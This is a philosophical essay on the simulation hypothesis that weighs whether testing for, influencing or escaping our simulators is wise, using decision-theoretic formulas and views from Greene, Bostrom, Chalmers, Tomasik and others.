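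Even a clear cubic pattern would not prove that we live in a simulation. Greene argues that such an abnormality would be either a real feature of a simulated world or an illusion programmed by the simulators, so we would be simulated in both cases. He leaves out the possibility that space is grainy in base reality and nobody is computing it. Physicists would argue about that for years, so the test is less informative and less dangerous than he supposes.

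Bostrom doubts that the test would detect anything. He expects simulators to supply only the detail that people look at or measure, and thinks that covering the whole observable universe with a uniform grid would be absurdly wasteful. Simulators could also alter instrument readings where necessary. He makes the same point about a 2017 result by the physicists Ringel and Kovrizhin, which some news outlets reported as proof that we are not simulated. The result concerns quantum systems that ordinary computers can't simulate efficiently, but simulators might have quantum computers, or might produce only the observations without computing the underlying system.

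*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) describes another test, which an experimenter has carried out. Cosmic radiation sometimes flips bits in computer memory. If radiation in the simulators' world were flipping the bits in ours, moving a computer within our world would not change its error rate. The experimenter moved one to a shielded underground bunker and the error rate fell significantly, so the errors come from radiation in our own world. This is almost no evidence about whether we are simulated, because we would see the same result if the simulators' hardware corrected its own errors.

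### Would simulators let us find out?

After Greene put his case in the *New York Times* in 2019, the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Don't Fear The Simulators*, on Slate Star Codex. He argued that simulators can react to our discovery only if they are watching us, in which case they will have known about the experiment years in advance, if only from press coverage, and can repair the flaw or fake the result. They presumably also run thousands or millions of simulations, and ours can't be the first in which somebody thought of the test. It would be strange for them to keep losing every simulation at the same stage and never fix the problem.

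This is a good reply, and it avoids an objection that Greene raises against other kinds of repair. Simulators who changed the laws of physics or people's desires to keep a simulation going could spoil the data they wanted. Faking a null result would instead keep our history closer to that of the unsimulated civilisation we are supposed to resemble, since that civilisation would run the same test and find nothing. If proof did get through, simulators could still edit memories. Bostrom also suggests that they could rerun the simulation from a saved point, though this might not help the people in the abandoned version.

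A careless simulator might still let us find proof. Alexander thinks that anyone who can simulate billions of people has almost free labour and no reason to be careless. However, if a test did succeed, that would be evidence that our simulators were careless or wanted us to know. Simulators who wanted us to know would have little reason to stop the simulation because we had found out, and careless ones might not notice that we had. A successful test would end the simulation only if the simulators were attentive enough to notice the discovery but hadn't prevented it, or if an automatic check stopped any simulation where something unexpected happened. Both are possible, and programmers today do write such checks.

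### Would a discovery spoil the research?

Greene exempts philosophy from his warning because unsimulated people can also think of the simulation argument and will draw the same conclusions from it. A simulated civilisation that takes the argument seriously has therefore not departed from the histories its simulators want to study. Bostrom agrees. Turchin and colleagues similarly think that undeniable glitches could lead to termination but philosophical speculation could not. The simulators Hanson describes, however, might object to the belief no matter how people arrived at it.

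The exemption weakens the original argument. If an argument can convince unsimulated people that they are simulated, so can a bad experiment. Suppose a laboratory in base reality announces that it has found the grid, everyone accepts the result, and nobody ever checks the faulty detector that produced it. The effects on society would be about the same as those of a true discovery. So simulators could learn how their own civilisation would react to such news from a simulation where the news is true.

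Greene could answer that most research isn't about this. Simulators studying how the world wars affected political systems wouldn't want an unrelated shock disrupting their data. But the damage would depend on how people reacted, and they might react mildly. We would still have hands, jobs and a changing climate. Greene himself accepts Chalmers's view that the simulation hypothesis is a claim about what the world is made of, and that ordinary beliefs would remain true. Many people already believe that somebody created the world, and they live ordinary lives. The news would probably affect physics departments more than elections, though nobody can be sure how a whole civilisation would respond.

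We can also doubt that simulators care only about unsimulated histories. They may suspect that they are simulated themselves, and would then want to know what happens to a world that finds out. If there were five levels of simulation and we were equally likely to be on any of them, the chance that our simulators live in base reality would be one in five. Some simulators might even stop the worlds that seem unlikely to make the discovery. Nobody knows how many levels there could be or what the people on each would want to study, but if we take the motive Greene suggests seriously, it is hard to rule these out.

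### Simulations inside simulations

We could overload the simulators' computers without ever finding out that we live in a simulation. If we ran ancestor simulations, they would use the same computers that run our own world. Bostrom noted in his 2003 paper that this might take too much computing power, in which case we should expect our simulation to be terminated when we are about to start running them.

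In *Historical Simulations*, Jenkins (2006) argued that simulators would want to avoid "stacking", his word for simulations within simulations, and would probably end each simulation when the technology to create them first became widely available within it. He estimated that this would happen in 2050 and concluded that long-range planning beyond that date would be futile. Even if he is right about the simulators, this conclusion is too strong, because planning becomes futile only for someone who is nearly certain of being simulated. Someone who accepts the date but has a credence of 0.3 in being simulated should still count 70 per cent of whatever a plan would achieve after 2050.

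Greene explains why simulators might stop a simulation instead of adapting it. A computer that simulates itself in full has to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on, so the program never finishes. Shortcuts could avoid the endless loop, but a single nested simulation might still use so much computing power that the simulators could no longer run many simulations at once. They could change the simulated world so that its computers failed or its people lost interest in simulating anyone, but this might ruin the research.

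We also cannot make ourselves safe by programming our simulations to stop before their inhabitants build their own. If we would do that, our simulators may have programmed our world to stop before we build any.

His main example is Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her own past. Each simulated Margaret finds her life indistinguishable from the original's. To prevent simulations within simulations, the program terminates any simulation in which Margaret chooses to run it and lets the others continue through a natural lifespan. Running the program is worth 1 to her if she is the original and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it is worth 0.

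The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the original, so Margaret should expect them all to make the same choice. If she decides to run the program, the original probably ran it too, creating millions of simulated Margarets. Suppose her credence in being simulated, given that she runs it, is 0.999. An evidential decision theorist then values running it at 0.001 − 0.999 = −0.998 and refuses.

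A causal decision theorist would run the program if their credence in being simulated is below a half. But this is the unstable kind of decision described in the first section. Their credence shifts as they lean towards one choice, so neither choice looks right once they have settled on it. Some causal decision theorists say their theory recommends neither option. Greene finds running it intuitively irrational. He adds that if Margaret expects to refuse for reasons the original shares, she should believe that she is the original, and that she had little reason to write the program.

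We are less certain than Margaret that starting a simulation would end our world, but we also have more to lose. If the end of our world would be 1,000 times as bad as running ancestor simulations would be good, they are not worth running when the chance of termination is above one in 1,001. This is why Greene thinks uncertainty about the simulators' rules, or about how many levels they allow, doesn't make it safe to proceed.

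One objection is that this argument would also apply to population growth and space travel, since they too increase the computing needed to simulate us. Greene replies that the computing these require is bounded and in principle predictable, whereas nested simulations could multiply without limit. That is a real difference, but a large bounded demand could also exceed the computing a simulator has available.

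Bostrom points out that simulators could prevent a civilisation from using too much computing power, or end the simulation without ending the people in it. Greene doesn't think we can rely on rescue, and compares the hope of being uploaded to paradise to speculative theology. Alexander, in the Slate Star Codex post, considers overload a more serious worry than experiments, but expects that we will have superintelligent advisers by the time we need to decide. This only postpones the question, but it doesn't need an answer now because nobody can build an ancestor simulation yet.

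### Choosing without the odds

For experiments, the decision can be written as a sum. Let p be your credence in being simulated, and q the chance that a test would give us proof if we are. Let K be the value of having the proof and L the loss if the simulation ends. Let t be the chance of termination if we find proof, minus the chance of termination if we don't. If finding nothing is worth nothing, the expected value of the test is

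pq(K − tL)

Whether the test is a good idea depends only on whether K is greater than tL. The product pq affects how much is at stake. A very low chance of success makes the expected harm small, which is why people sometimes call such tests harmless, but it reduces the expected benefit in the same proportion.

K seems modest. Proof would satisfy a deep curiosity, but it might change few decisions. In the earlier retirement example, becoming certain that you were simulated would lower the expected payoff of saving from 8.5 to 5, still more than the 4 it costs. Since L includes everyone's future, even a very small positive t would make tL larger than K.

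We can't estimate t. Suppose p is 0.3, q is one in a million and t is 0.1. The test then adds a three in 100 million chance of termination, which is more than 300 times smaller than the 0.001 per cent in Greene's collider example. With eight billion people alive, that is still an expected loss of 240 lives. If t is 0.001, the expected loss is 2.4 lives. If simulators are more likely to stop worlds that fail to find out, t is negative and the test saves lives in expectation.

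Critics say Greene's argument resembles Pascal's Wager, which says we should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite. He replies that his argument needs only a specific possibility with a finite probability and a large but finite harm, and that people can dispute his estimates like any others. This answers the formal objection, but in practice the estimates are so uncertain that the choice of t determines the conclusion. Appealing to caution doesn't help either, because someone who worries that simulators stop ignorant worlds could make the same appeal in favour of testing.

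The motive Greene describes still seems somewhat more likely than the opposite one. We know of many uses for simulations that an unplanned shock would spoil, but few that would give simulators a reason to punish ignorance. This suggests that t is positive but small, and smaller still because a result is easy to fake.

A small t does not justify closing cosmic-ray observatories. They produce ordinary science whether or not we are simulated, so this benefit isn't multiplied by the tiny pq. Unsimulated astronomers would build them too. An experiment meant only to settle whether we are simulated would have no such benefit. We would lose little by postponing it, but we could not undo a termination. Bostrom also thinks we should probably not run a decisive test if one existed, though he doubts anyone could design one. He compares trying to hack the simulation to trying to cause a nuclear explosion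 by smashing two rocks together, which is foolish because it can't work and would be more foolish if it could.

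## Would simulated people try to affect the world outside?

A physicist who looks for a grid in cosmic rays wants to learn about the world outside. Someone more ambitious might want to change it, for example by persuading the simulators to help us or by moving to their world. That person would need a way to affect the outside world and enough motive to accept the risk. Ability and motive don't always go together, since a laboratory mouse affects the result of a drug trial without wanting to, and a prisoner may want to influence a government that will never hear of him.

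Some people want to try. In *Hacking the Simulation*, Yampolskiy (2022) mentions news reports from 2016 about private efforts to fund research into breaking us out of the simulation, but he knew of no later news about them.

### How an act could reach the outside

Hanson points out that if we are simulated, we can influence the real world only through whoever is observing the simulation. He warns people who want to change "real" history, or who care what "real" people think of them, that this is harder than it seems. When a simulated general wins a battle, the victory changes a record on somebody's computer in base reality. Any further effect there, such as a change in borders, depends on what somebody does about that record.

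One way you might affect the world outside a simulation is by being noticed. An observer might admire you, pity you or learn something from you, and then act differently. For this to work, somebody has to look at your part of the record, your act has to stand out, and the observer has to respond as you hoped. If the chances of these are one in ten, one in a thousand and one in a hundred, the chance of all three is one in a million. These figures are guesses, but multiplying any plausible figures quickly gives a small chance.

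Observers who care about us might still never respond. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, notes that a simulator who can reach every part of our world may hold back because the purpose of the simulation requires it. He compares this with parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. Even if a legal serum could guarantee that the child would want to, they might refuse to use it out of respect for the child's autonomy.

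The forum post *Implications of living within a Simulation* raises the possibility that observing us is not the purpose of the simulation, in which case drawing attention to ourselves may be unwise. It suggests that simulators might remove any life that strains their simulation, which would explain why we see no aliens. The absence of aliens is weak evidence of this danger, because we would also see none if the simulators had only ever simulated one inhabited planet.

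Simulators can also use what happens here without paying attention to anyone in particular. If they run a thousand histories to see how many civilisations survive the invention of nuclear weapons, whether ours survives changes the count by one, and the count might affect what they do next.

Finally, our actions can affect whether the simulators stop the simulation, let it continue or run it again. Hanson's advice to be entertaining and take part in pivotal events is meant to keep a simulation going. He adds that being a martyr might even be good for you, if your story is so compelling that other people want to simulate you too. In the forum thread *Deliberately trying to annoy simulators?*, a participant had considered getting a mention in a prizewinning author's novel, so that anyone who simulated the novel's world would have to simulate the participant too. It's doubtful that being simulated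 repeatedly is a benefit, however, because a martyr would suffer the martyrdom again in every run.

Hanson's point needs a small amendment, because we can affect how much computing power it takes to simulate us even if nobody is watching. Tomasik (2016) describes a worrying example in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*. Suppose the simulators model every animal's neurons in detail but treat rocks and water crudely. Someone who reduces wild habitat, to spare animals short and painful lives, also saves the simulators computing power. The simulators might then use it to run more worlds like ours, full of wild animals.

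The size of this effect depends on how much of the computing goes to animals. Let s be that share, and let x be the fraction by which animal numbers fall. Each simulation now needs 1 − sx times as much computing as before, so a fixed budget pays for 1/(1 − sx) times as many simulations. The total number of animals in all of them is multiplied by

(1 − x) / (1 − sx)

If all the computing goes to animals (s = 1), cutting the animals in each world by ten per cent makes room for about 11 per cent more worlds, so the total doesn't change. If half the computing goes to weather and other things, the total falls by 5.3 per cent instead of ten. Tomasik adds that simulators doing science may need only a certain number of simulations, and would then use the freed computing for something else, which could contain less suffering or more.

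### Could we help the simulators?

For someone who wants to do good outside, supplying information looks like the most promising route. If simulators run many simulations for scientific discovery, a person in a short simulation might teach them something, and the benefits could spread far beyond the simulation. Tomasik considers this argument weak for four reasons:

- Simulators who want to learn about the universe in general have better tools. They could use artificial general intelligence directly, instead of building a fake world full of primates, few of whom do any research.
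- If we help just by showing how civilisations develop, that gives us no reason to prefer one act to another.
- If ours is one of a great many simulations, our information adds little. Tomasik compares it to one response in a survey of 5,000 people.
- The simulators' values may be opposed to ours, so we may not want to help them.

The first two reasons cover different kinds of knowledge. Simulators who want a theorem have more direct ways to get it than simulating a mathematician, and they have probably proved it already. But a simulation may be the only way to learn how history goes, and somebody who does strange things to send the simulators a message makes our world a worse sample of that history. The exception is a simulation meant to predict one particular choice, since that choice is what the simulators want to learn.

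Our contribution is small, as the survey comparison shows, but that doesn't mean we can ignore it. One response in 5,000 moves a percentage by at most 0.02 points. However, if opinion is evenly divided, one more response has about a one per cent chance of deciding which side has the majority, and the resulting decision could affect a huge number of people. Our contribution would also be larger if copies of us in other simulations made the same choice. The greater difficulty is that we don't know what question the simulators are asking or which answer would lead them to do something good.

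*If we live in a simulation, what does that imply?*, another forum post, suggests that the simulators are probably our descendants, or at least much like us, which makes it less likely that their values are completely opposed to ours. But they would be only those of our descendants who were willing to recreate a history with this much suffering in it, and many of us would not want to help them with whatever they do next.

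### What would anyone want from base reality?

Yampolskiy gives many reasons for wanting access to base reality. People there may have real knowledge and far more computing power, which would allow discoveries impossible here. They may also have answers about our origins, consciousness and purpose. Access might bring immortality, protection from termination and the power to end suffering in our world. He adds that escape would prove the simulation hypothesis.

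How much these reasons matter depends on what you care about. If you care only about your own experience, affecting the world outside is worthwhile only if it improves that experience. Sending the simulators a brilliant idea, for example, would be worthless to you unless they rewarded you or you enjoyed the thought of having sent it. If you care about everyone in your own world, resources outside the simulation are valuable for what they could do inside it, such as keeping it running or curing diseases.

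If you care about people at every level of reality, it also matters what the simulators would otherwise have done with their computers. If you persuade them to run our world for another century, and they make room by cancelling a century in another world that is just as happy, everyone here gains but total wellbeing does not change. Termination is also a smaller loss if a similar world takes our place, at least for someone who counts only total wellbeing. Many people would disagree, because they think it is worse to cut short the lives of existing people than to fail to start new ones.

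Yampolskiy argues that if our world is not real, access to the real one would let us find out what our terminal goals should be, meaning what we should want for its own sake. Escape should therefore be useful to any intelligent agent, whatever it wants. He is right that the facts could redirect our efforts. If you are trying to help strangers abroad and learn that the simulation doesn't include them, you should help someone else. But your terminal goal would still be to help people. Learning why the simulators made us would tell us about their goals, not what ours should be, just as a child who learns that their parents had them to inherit the farm doesn't thereby gain a reason to want it.

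Escape is also less useful than he suggests for an agent who cares only about things inside the simulation. Someone who wants their own garden to flourish benefits from more computing power in base reality only if they can use it to affect the garden. Even then, trying to escape might put the garden at risk.

He also writes that people who want to be effective should work on improving the real world and not the simulated one. Yet he says in the same passage that our suffering is real even if we live in a simulation. If so, preventing it does real good, and people can be effective inside the simulation. The better argument for working on the outside world is that more people may live there, but this matters only if we can affect their lives and know what would be good for them.

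Yampolskiy and Bostrom also disagree about the ethics. Yampolskiy thinks that if our world is an experiment on conscious beings, it is unethical, and its subjects should be able to withdraw and perhaps even seek retribution. Bostrom recommends humility. His 2024 draft is mainly about what sort of superintelligence we should build, but much of its reasoning applies to simulated people. He thinks we probably live under a "cosmic host", his term for the beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, and that simulators may be among them. If the host has norms, we would have prudential reasons to respect them, since our fate may depend on it, and moral reasons too. Similarly, if you share a sleeping compartment with strangers who want the window open, you have a reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it.

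The comparison with a guest is imperfect because guests choose to visit and can leave. We never agreed to be here, so we may well owe the simulators less than a guest owes a host. But a right to withdraw doesn't include a right to endanger others. A patient may leave a drug trial at any time, but may not harm other people in the process. Similarly, an attempt to escape that might get our world terminated would put everyone else at risk without their consent.

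### Is a simulated life worse?

In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers argues that the objects around us would be real even if we were in a simulation, and that we could live a good life there. If he is right, base reality loses much of its appeal, which comes from the thought that life in a simulation would be fake. He starts from the view that physical theories describe only how things behave and relate to one another. A photon is then whatever plays the part of a photon in the theory. In a simulation, some digital process plays that part, so photons exist and are digital, and so do desks and trees.

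The philosopher Terry Horgan objects that we are directly acquainted with space, and that nothing inside a computer is arranged in space as we experience it. Chalmers replies that science has already corrected our experience in similar ways. We see an apple as coated in a simple redness that does not appear in physics, but the apple is still red. Physicists have also replaced the flat, absolute space we seem to see, but Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall. Finding out that space is digital would be another such correction. The reply depends on the view that physics describes only structure, which is popular among philosophers but Horgan would probably reject.

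Chalmers is inclined to think that life in a simulation is roughly as good as life in an unsimulated world with the same structure and minds, though the unsimulated world might be slightly better because it is natural or fundamental. If he is right, being in base reality has little value in itself, so someone who wants to leave needs a more specific reason, such as a longer life outside. Such reasons may exist, since even if life here is good, life outside could be better. But the better our lives are here, the more we could lose by provoking the simulators.

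The philosopher Grace Helton raises a harder case, in which you are the only person in the simulation with a mind. She argues that you would lack all knowledge of other people, and that for many of us this knowledge matters more than any other. Chalmers agrees that the situation would be very bad, but he thinks it would be bad because your friends had no minds, not because you lacked knowledge. If they do have minds and you merely can't prove it, you have lost very little. Even if no one else had a mind, a gardener, a mathematician or an explorer might keep much of what makes their life worth living.

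Chalmers thinks most simulated people live in simulations with many inhabitants, so he doubts that any of us is alone in one, as in Helton's case. He grants that being simulated might make this slightly more likely, which perhaps gives each of us some reason to hope that we are not simulated. That hope is not a reason to contact the simulators, since no message to them would give minds to friends who lack them. But if you really were alone, any conscious simulators would be your only possible company, so the social motive for contacting them is strongest in the kind of simulation that Chalmers considers improbable.

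### Would termination end our experience?

So far we have assumed that termination would be the end for everyone inside. The physicist Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, denies this for some simulations. In his theory, you are a "self state", roughly all the information that describes you at one moment. Many computers in many worlds might hold that information, but you are not located in any of them. What you will probably experience next is whatever an ideal method of induction would predict from your self state alone.

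Call your self state x. The theory distinguishes two probabilities:

- P₁(y|x) is the chance that you will experience y next.
- P₃(y|x) is the chance that a particular physical record of you, such as the one on a simulator's computer, will show y next.

In everyday life P₁ and P₃ are almost equal, which is why you can make your friend happy by hugging the body you see. Müller imagines a case where they differ. You have a simulated world on your desk, and you place a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to the house of one of its inhabitants, Charlie. The Charlie on your screen is about to be very surprised, so P₃ has changed. But nothing in her self state made a rabbit likely, so P₁ hasn't changed. According to the theory, Charlie will probably go on living in a world without the rabbit, and the person on your screen is now somebody else who shares her memories.

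Switching off the computer has a similar result. The record of Charlie ends, but the laws of her world are still the best explanation of her self state, so her prospects hardly change. Müller compares such a simulation to a film rather than a zoo, because you can destroy a film without harming its characters. This holds only if the simulation is closed, meaning no information enters it from outside.

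If he is right, people in a closed simulation have almost nothing to fear from termination, which seems to make it safer to provoke the simulators. But a selfish person would also have much less to gain, because a reply or a rescue would be an intervention from outside, like the rabbit, and the person who received it would probably not be you. If information regularly enters our world from outside, though, the outside world may be part of the best explanation of our experience. In that case the simulators could reward us, but termination could also harm us.

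Müller's theory would also change p, your credence that you are simulated. He rejects the principle that you are probably simulated if most people like you are. He also sees no factual difference between being in base reality and being in an accurate closed simulation of it. If you accept this, p can only be the probability that you are in a simulation that receives outside information.

Few people should rely on this theory yet. Müller says nobody could check his claims about simulated people from the outside, since a survivor and a newly created person with the same memories would give the same answers. His current mathematical model cannot represent forgetting, and he intends to replace it. Someone who gives the theory a ten per cent chance of being right, and who thinks we are in a closed simulation if we are in one at all, could lower their estimate of the expected loss from termination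 by about a tenth. This would rarely change a decision, because our estimates of the chance of termination could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### When is it worth trying?

Suppose you are considering an attempt to affect the world outside. Let q be the chance that it has the effect you want if you are simulated, minus the chance that it has the opposite effect. Let V be the value of that effect, t the added risk of termination, L the loss if the simulation ends, and c the cost of trying. You pay the cost in any case, but the attempt can bring the gain or the loss only if you are simulated. It is therefore worth making if

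p(qV − tL) > c

The risk has a separate term here because simulators might end the simulation whether or not you get what you wanted.

Yampolskiy writes that people who take the simulation hypothesis seriously, giving it some probability p, should be equally committed to thinking about escape. This doesn't follow, because if tL is larger than qV, trying to escape is a mistake even for someone who is certain of being simulated. He does acknowledge that the chance of finding a way out is probably much lower than p.

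The condition also covers Tomasik's reasons against trying to help simulators. If the simulators have better tools than we do, or we don't know which act would help, q is small. If ours is one of a million simulations, V is small. If the simulators' values are as likely to be bad as good, helping them has an expected value of about zero.

We can't estimate q or t with any confidence, but for some attempts we can estimate their ratio. An act that simulators have to notice before they can help you is also one that might make them end the simulation. Suppose the chance that they notice is n. Once they have noticed, there is a chance h that they do what you hoped and a chance u that they terminate the simulation. Then q is nh, t is nu, and qV is greater than tL if

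hV > uL

The chance of being noticed cancels out, so the decision depends only on how the simulators would react if they noticed you. An automatic check that ended any unusual simulation would increase t without increasing q, so this version is, if anything, too favourable to trying to affect the world outside.

Take a selfish person who expects to live another 40 years and hopes for 1,000 extra years in the simulators' world. Use the earlier guesses, so that n is one in 10,000 and h is one in a hundred, and let u be one in a hundred as well. Then q and t are both one in a million. For p, we can use the 20 per cent that *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* attributes to Bostrom. The left side of the condition is

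0.2 × (0.001 − 0.00004) = 0.000192 years

or about an hour and 40 minutes. Our selfish person should try if it takes less time than that, and otherwise should do something more enjoyable. They would also have to expect the reward within their lifetime, which depends on how fast our world runs compared with the simulators'. If u is more than 25 times h, they shouldn't try at all.

Other people would lose far more from termination. With eight billion people who have 40 years left on average, L is 320 billion life-years, even if we ignore future generations. The table shows how the balance changes with what a person cares about. Its last column gives the highest value of u/h at which a free attempt would be worth making.

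| What the person cares about | V, in life-years | L, in life-years | Highest u/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own next 40 years | 1,000 | 40 | 25 |
| Their own last month | 1,000 | 0.083 | 12,000 |
| Everyone in our world | 320 billion | 320 billion | 1 |
| Everyone at every level, if the simulators rely on our simulation alone | 10¹⁵ | 320 billion | 3,125 |
| Everyone at every level, if ours is one of a million simulations | 10⁹ | 320 billion | 0.003 |

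A selfish person with a month to live has so little to lose that no risk of termination would deter them from trying. Someone who cares about everyone in our world, and hopes the simulators will double the value of all our remaining lives, has reason to try only if help is more likely than termination.

The impartial person's decision depends almost entirely on V. Suppose a discovery of ours would give each of a thousand trillion people outside one more year of life. If the simulators could learn it only from us, the attempt would be worth about 200 million life-years in expectation, and almost any cost would be acceptable. If they run a million simulations and ours supplies a millionth of the benefit, V falls to a billion. The expected value is then

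0.2 × (1,000 − 320,000) = −63,800 life-years

and an impartial person should not try even if it costs nothing. The second case seems much closer to the truth, because simulators who can run one world like ours can probably run many, and few would leave an important discovery to a single simulation of primates.

In these examples, one person's interests also conflict with everyone else's. With the same q and t, the selfish person gains less than two hours and exposes everyone else to an expected loss of about 64,000 life-years. If such an attempt had any real chance of being noticed, the rest of us would have good reason to stop it. Greene's warning about dangerous experiments involves the same conflict, since one laboratory could put the whole simulation at risk.

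The condition supports Bostrom's advice not to try to hack the simulation, at least for people who care about others. An attack is unlikely to work and is the kind of act most likely to annoy the simulators. He notes that if they want to talk to us, they could easily open a window in front of us with a message in it, or lift us into their own level of reality.

Peaceful acts that are worthwhile anyway are different. If you would enjoy writing a good novel, or want to be kind to your neighbours, c is zero or negative, and the small chance that somebody outside will admire you is a bonus. The possibility that you are in a simulation would count against such acts only if they made termination more likely, and we have little reason to think they do. People in base reality also write novels and help their neighbours, so a simulator who wants an accurate history should expect us to do the same.

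Defiance is harder to assess because its value doesn't depend on success. The participant who started the thread about annoying simulators saw dignity in rebelling and choosing one's own path, even if the simulators responded by ending one's existence. For someone who feels this way, rebelling has value in itself, which reduces c rather than adding to V. That may be reason enough for a person who would bear the consequences alone, but ending the simulation would also end the lives of people who never wanted to rebel.

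## How do different rates of time inside and outside change the choice?

The selfish person who hoped for 1,000 extra years in the simulators' world has to be alive when the simulators respond. Whether they are depends on the speed ratio, r, which is the number of years a simulation's inhabitants experience (subjective time) for each year that passes for the simulators (outside time). If r is 1,000, an 80-year life takes about a month of outside time.

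Nobody inside a simulation can measure r. As Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020) point out in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, inhabitants can only compare the speed of one thing in their world with the speed of another. If everything slows down equally, including their own thoughts, they notice nothing. So if r matters to your choice, you have to assign probabilities to several possible values of it.

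The table converts between time inside and outside the simulation. The highest ratio, about 6 × 10¹⁰, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, in which half a billion years pass inside a simulation during three days outside. The other ratios are only examples.

| Speed ratio | One outside second, as lived inside | One outside day, as lived inside | 40 subjective years, as measured outside |
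|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 seconds | 86 seconds | 40,000 years |
| 1 | 1 second | 1 day | 40 years |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 2.7 years | 15 days |
| 1 million | 12 days | 2,700 years | 21 minutes |
| 6 × 10¹⁰ | 1,900 years | 167 million years | 0.02 seconds |

### Fast, equal and slow simulations

Simulators who want results would prefer a fast simulation, where r is well above 1. Greene's Margaret can simulate her whole life in a few seconds. If an 80-year life takes five seconds, r is about 500 million. Tomasik also expects a simulated year to take much less than a year outside, because he assumes the hardware will be fast.

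The forum post *Subjective relativity, time dilation and divergence* estimates that an electronic brain could think a million times faster than ours, and so live through a year every thirty seconds. It also describes how the speed of light limits how fast a mind can think. The parts of a mind have to exchange signals, so a faster mind has to fit into a smaller space.

The same limit would apply to a whole simulated world if the simulators' physics is like ours. Suppose they store opposite sides of our planet at opposite ends of a computer. At a ratio of one million, a signal has to cross the computer in a millionth of the time that light takes to cross the Earth, so the computer can be at most 13 metres wide. At the ratio in Yudkowsky's story, the maximum is 0.2 millimetres. Simulators could avoid this limit by faking the timing of distant events, or their physics might be different. Still,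 very high ratios look harder to reach for a planet than for one person.

A simulation that runs at the same speed as the outside world (r = 1) suits people who want to visit it. If Hanson's partygoer from the future has an evening to spend and still has an ordinary brain, the party has to run at a normal pace. So his advice about keeping visiting players happy applies mainly to simulations with r near 1, unless the visitors also speed up their own minds.

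A simulation could run slowly, with r below 1, if it included too much detail. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, Aaronson explains that, according to some current ideas in physics, about 10¹²² qubits (units of quantum information) would describe our observable universe. If so, a quantum computer could simulate it, and in principle so could an ordinary one. But Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard think simulating quantum effects on ordinary computers would be too slow for all but the simplest simulations, unless the simulators were infinitely patient. They therefore expect a simulation of our world would most probably run on quantum computers.

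The ratio can also change over time. If simulators fill in detail only when someone needs it, they have more to compute as the inhabitants build computers and use them heavily. Unless the simulators add hardware, the simulation slows down. Our own data centres could be lowering r now, and we would have no way to tell.

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard doubt that many simulations are very slow, because a slow simulation is less useful to the people who run it. They expect most advanced civilisations to simulate fewer people at a faster rate.

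### Time to think

A fast simulation gives its inhabitants a long time to think between outside events. In Yudkowsky's story, signals from outside arrive ten years apart for the inhabitants, which is about five thousandths of a second for the senders. This would look like a great advantage if you wanted to influence the outside world. In a simulation that runs a million times faster than the outside, scientists could spend 114 years preparing for something that will happen outside in an hour.

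The extra time mostly benefits the civilisation rather than any individual, since nobody who starts a 114-year project lives to finish it. The inhabitants also receive little new information from outside during that time. *Subjective relativity, time dilation and divergence* notes that a mind a million times faster than ours would find its internet connection a million times slower. Similarly, if the simulators accidentally reveal one fact about their world every hour of their own time, the inhabitants wait 114 years for each one.

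Simulators can also remove the advantage whenever they like by pausing or slowing the simulation. If a program alerts them to something unusual, they can pause the simulation, spend a year discussing the event and then resume, and no time will have passed inside. They could also rewind the simulation to a point before the inhabitants learned something important.

The inhabitants can't easily plan in secret either. If the simulation runs on ordinary computers, the simulators can copy anything in it without leaving a trace. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard show that a quantum simulation would protect us very little. Measuring all of its quantum information would destroy it, but our thoughts are almost certainly classical and highly redundant, so simulators could read them by measuring only a tiny part. Encryption wouldn't stop them, because they control the hardware and could send our data through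 a circuit that skips the encryption.

However, simulators would need automatic monitors to keep up with the reading. When r is one million, a person who watches a simulation for an hour at normal speed sees one hour out of 114 years. So a high ratio gives the inhabitants a real advantage only over simulators who haven't set up any monitoring, and in that case nobody is paying attention to the inhabitants either.

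### Answers that come late

Suppose you do something that impresses the simulators, and they take a day to decide on a reward. If time inside runs a million times faster than outside, the reward arrives about 2,700 years later for those inside. A self-interested person who will be dead by then gains nothing from it, unless the simulators revive them from a stored record and they regard the revived person as themselves.

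Even someone who could live that long might not care about the reward. If you discount the future by 1 per cent per subjective year, a reward 2,700 of those years away keeps about a trillionth of its value, so a billion happy years starting then would be worth less than one happy day now.

*Subjective relativity, time dilation and divergence* draws a broader conclusion from delays like this. As minds speed up, any project in the slow outside world means giving up more of what they could be doing among themselves, so they will turn inwards. The post uses this to explain why we see no aliens. Several readers disagreed in the comments:

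- A mind that thinks a million times faster may also live a million times longer in subjective terms, which would make up for its impatience.
- It could sleep through the wait.
- How much it discounts the future should depend on how long it expects to live and how far ahead it can plan, and thinking speed doesn't settle either.

These are good replies for the long-lived electronic minds the post describes, but they don't help us much. We have a few decades left and can't sleep through 2,700 years, so a selfish person in a fast simulation would do better to ignore the outside world.

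Whether to discount by subjective years or outside years also depends on why you discount. Subjective years are the right unit if you are impatient or might die, and outside years are right if the simulators might lose interest or go bankrupt. At a rate of 1 per cent per outside year, a delay of one outside day reduces the value of the reward by only about 0.003 per cent, however many years pass inside.

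People who want to benefit the simulators' world have no reason to discount for the inhabitants' wait. If a simulated scientist discovers a cure that the simulators can use, and patients outside receive it a day later in their own time, those patients have waited only a day, even though the scientist has been dead for more than two thousand years in simulated time.

A selfish person who was willing to spend up to an hour and 40 minutes on attracting the simulators' attention should spend less if the response may come after they die. Suppose they give equal credence to three possibilities: time inside runs at the same rate as time outside, 1,000 times faster, or a million times faster. Suppose they also expect the simulators to take a month of outside time over any response, kind or hostile. The person would then wait a month, 82 years or 82,000 years. Only the first wait is shorter than the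 40 years they have left, so the expected reward and the expected loss both fall to a third, and they should spend at most 34 minutes.

Help may take longer than termination, however, because simulators probably have to think before they reward anyone, while an automatic check can end a simulation at once. Without this delay, someone who cares about everyone alive in our world should make an attempt only if help is more likely than termination. If help arrives in time in only one case out of three, but termination is always immediate, help has to be more than three times as likely as termination. So the possibility of a high ratio is a reason for people who care about others to be more careful.

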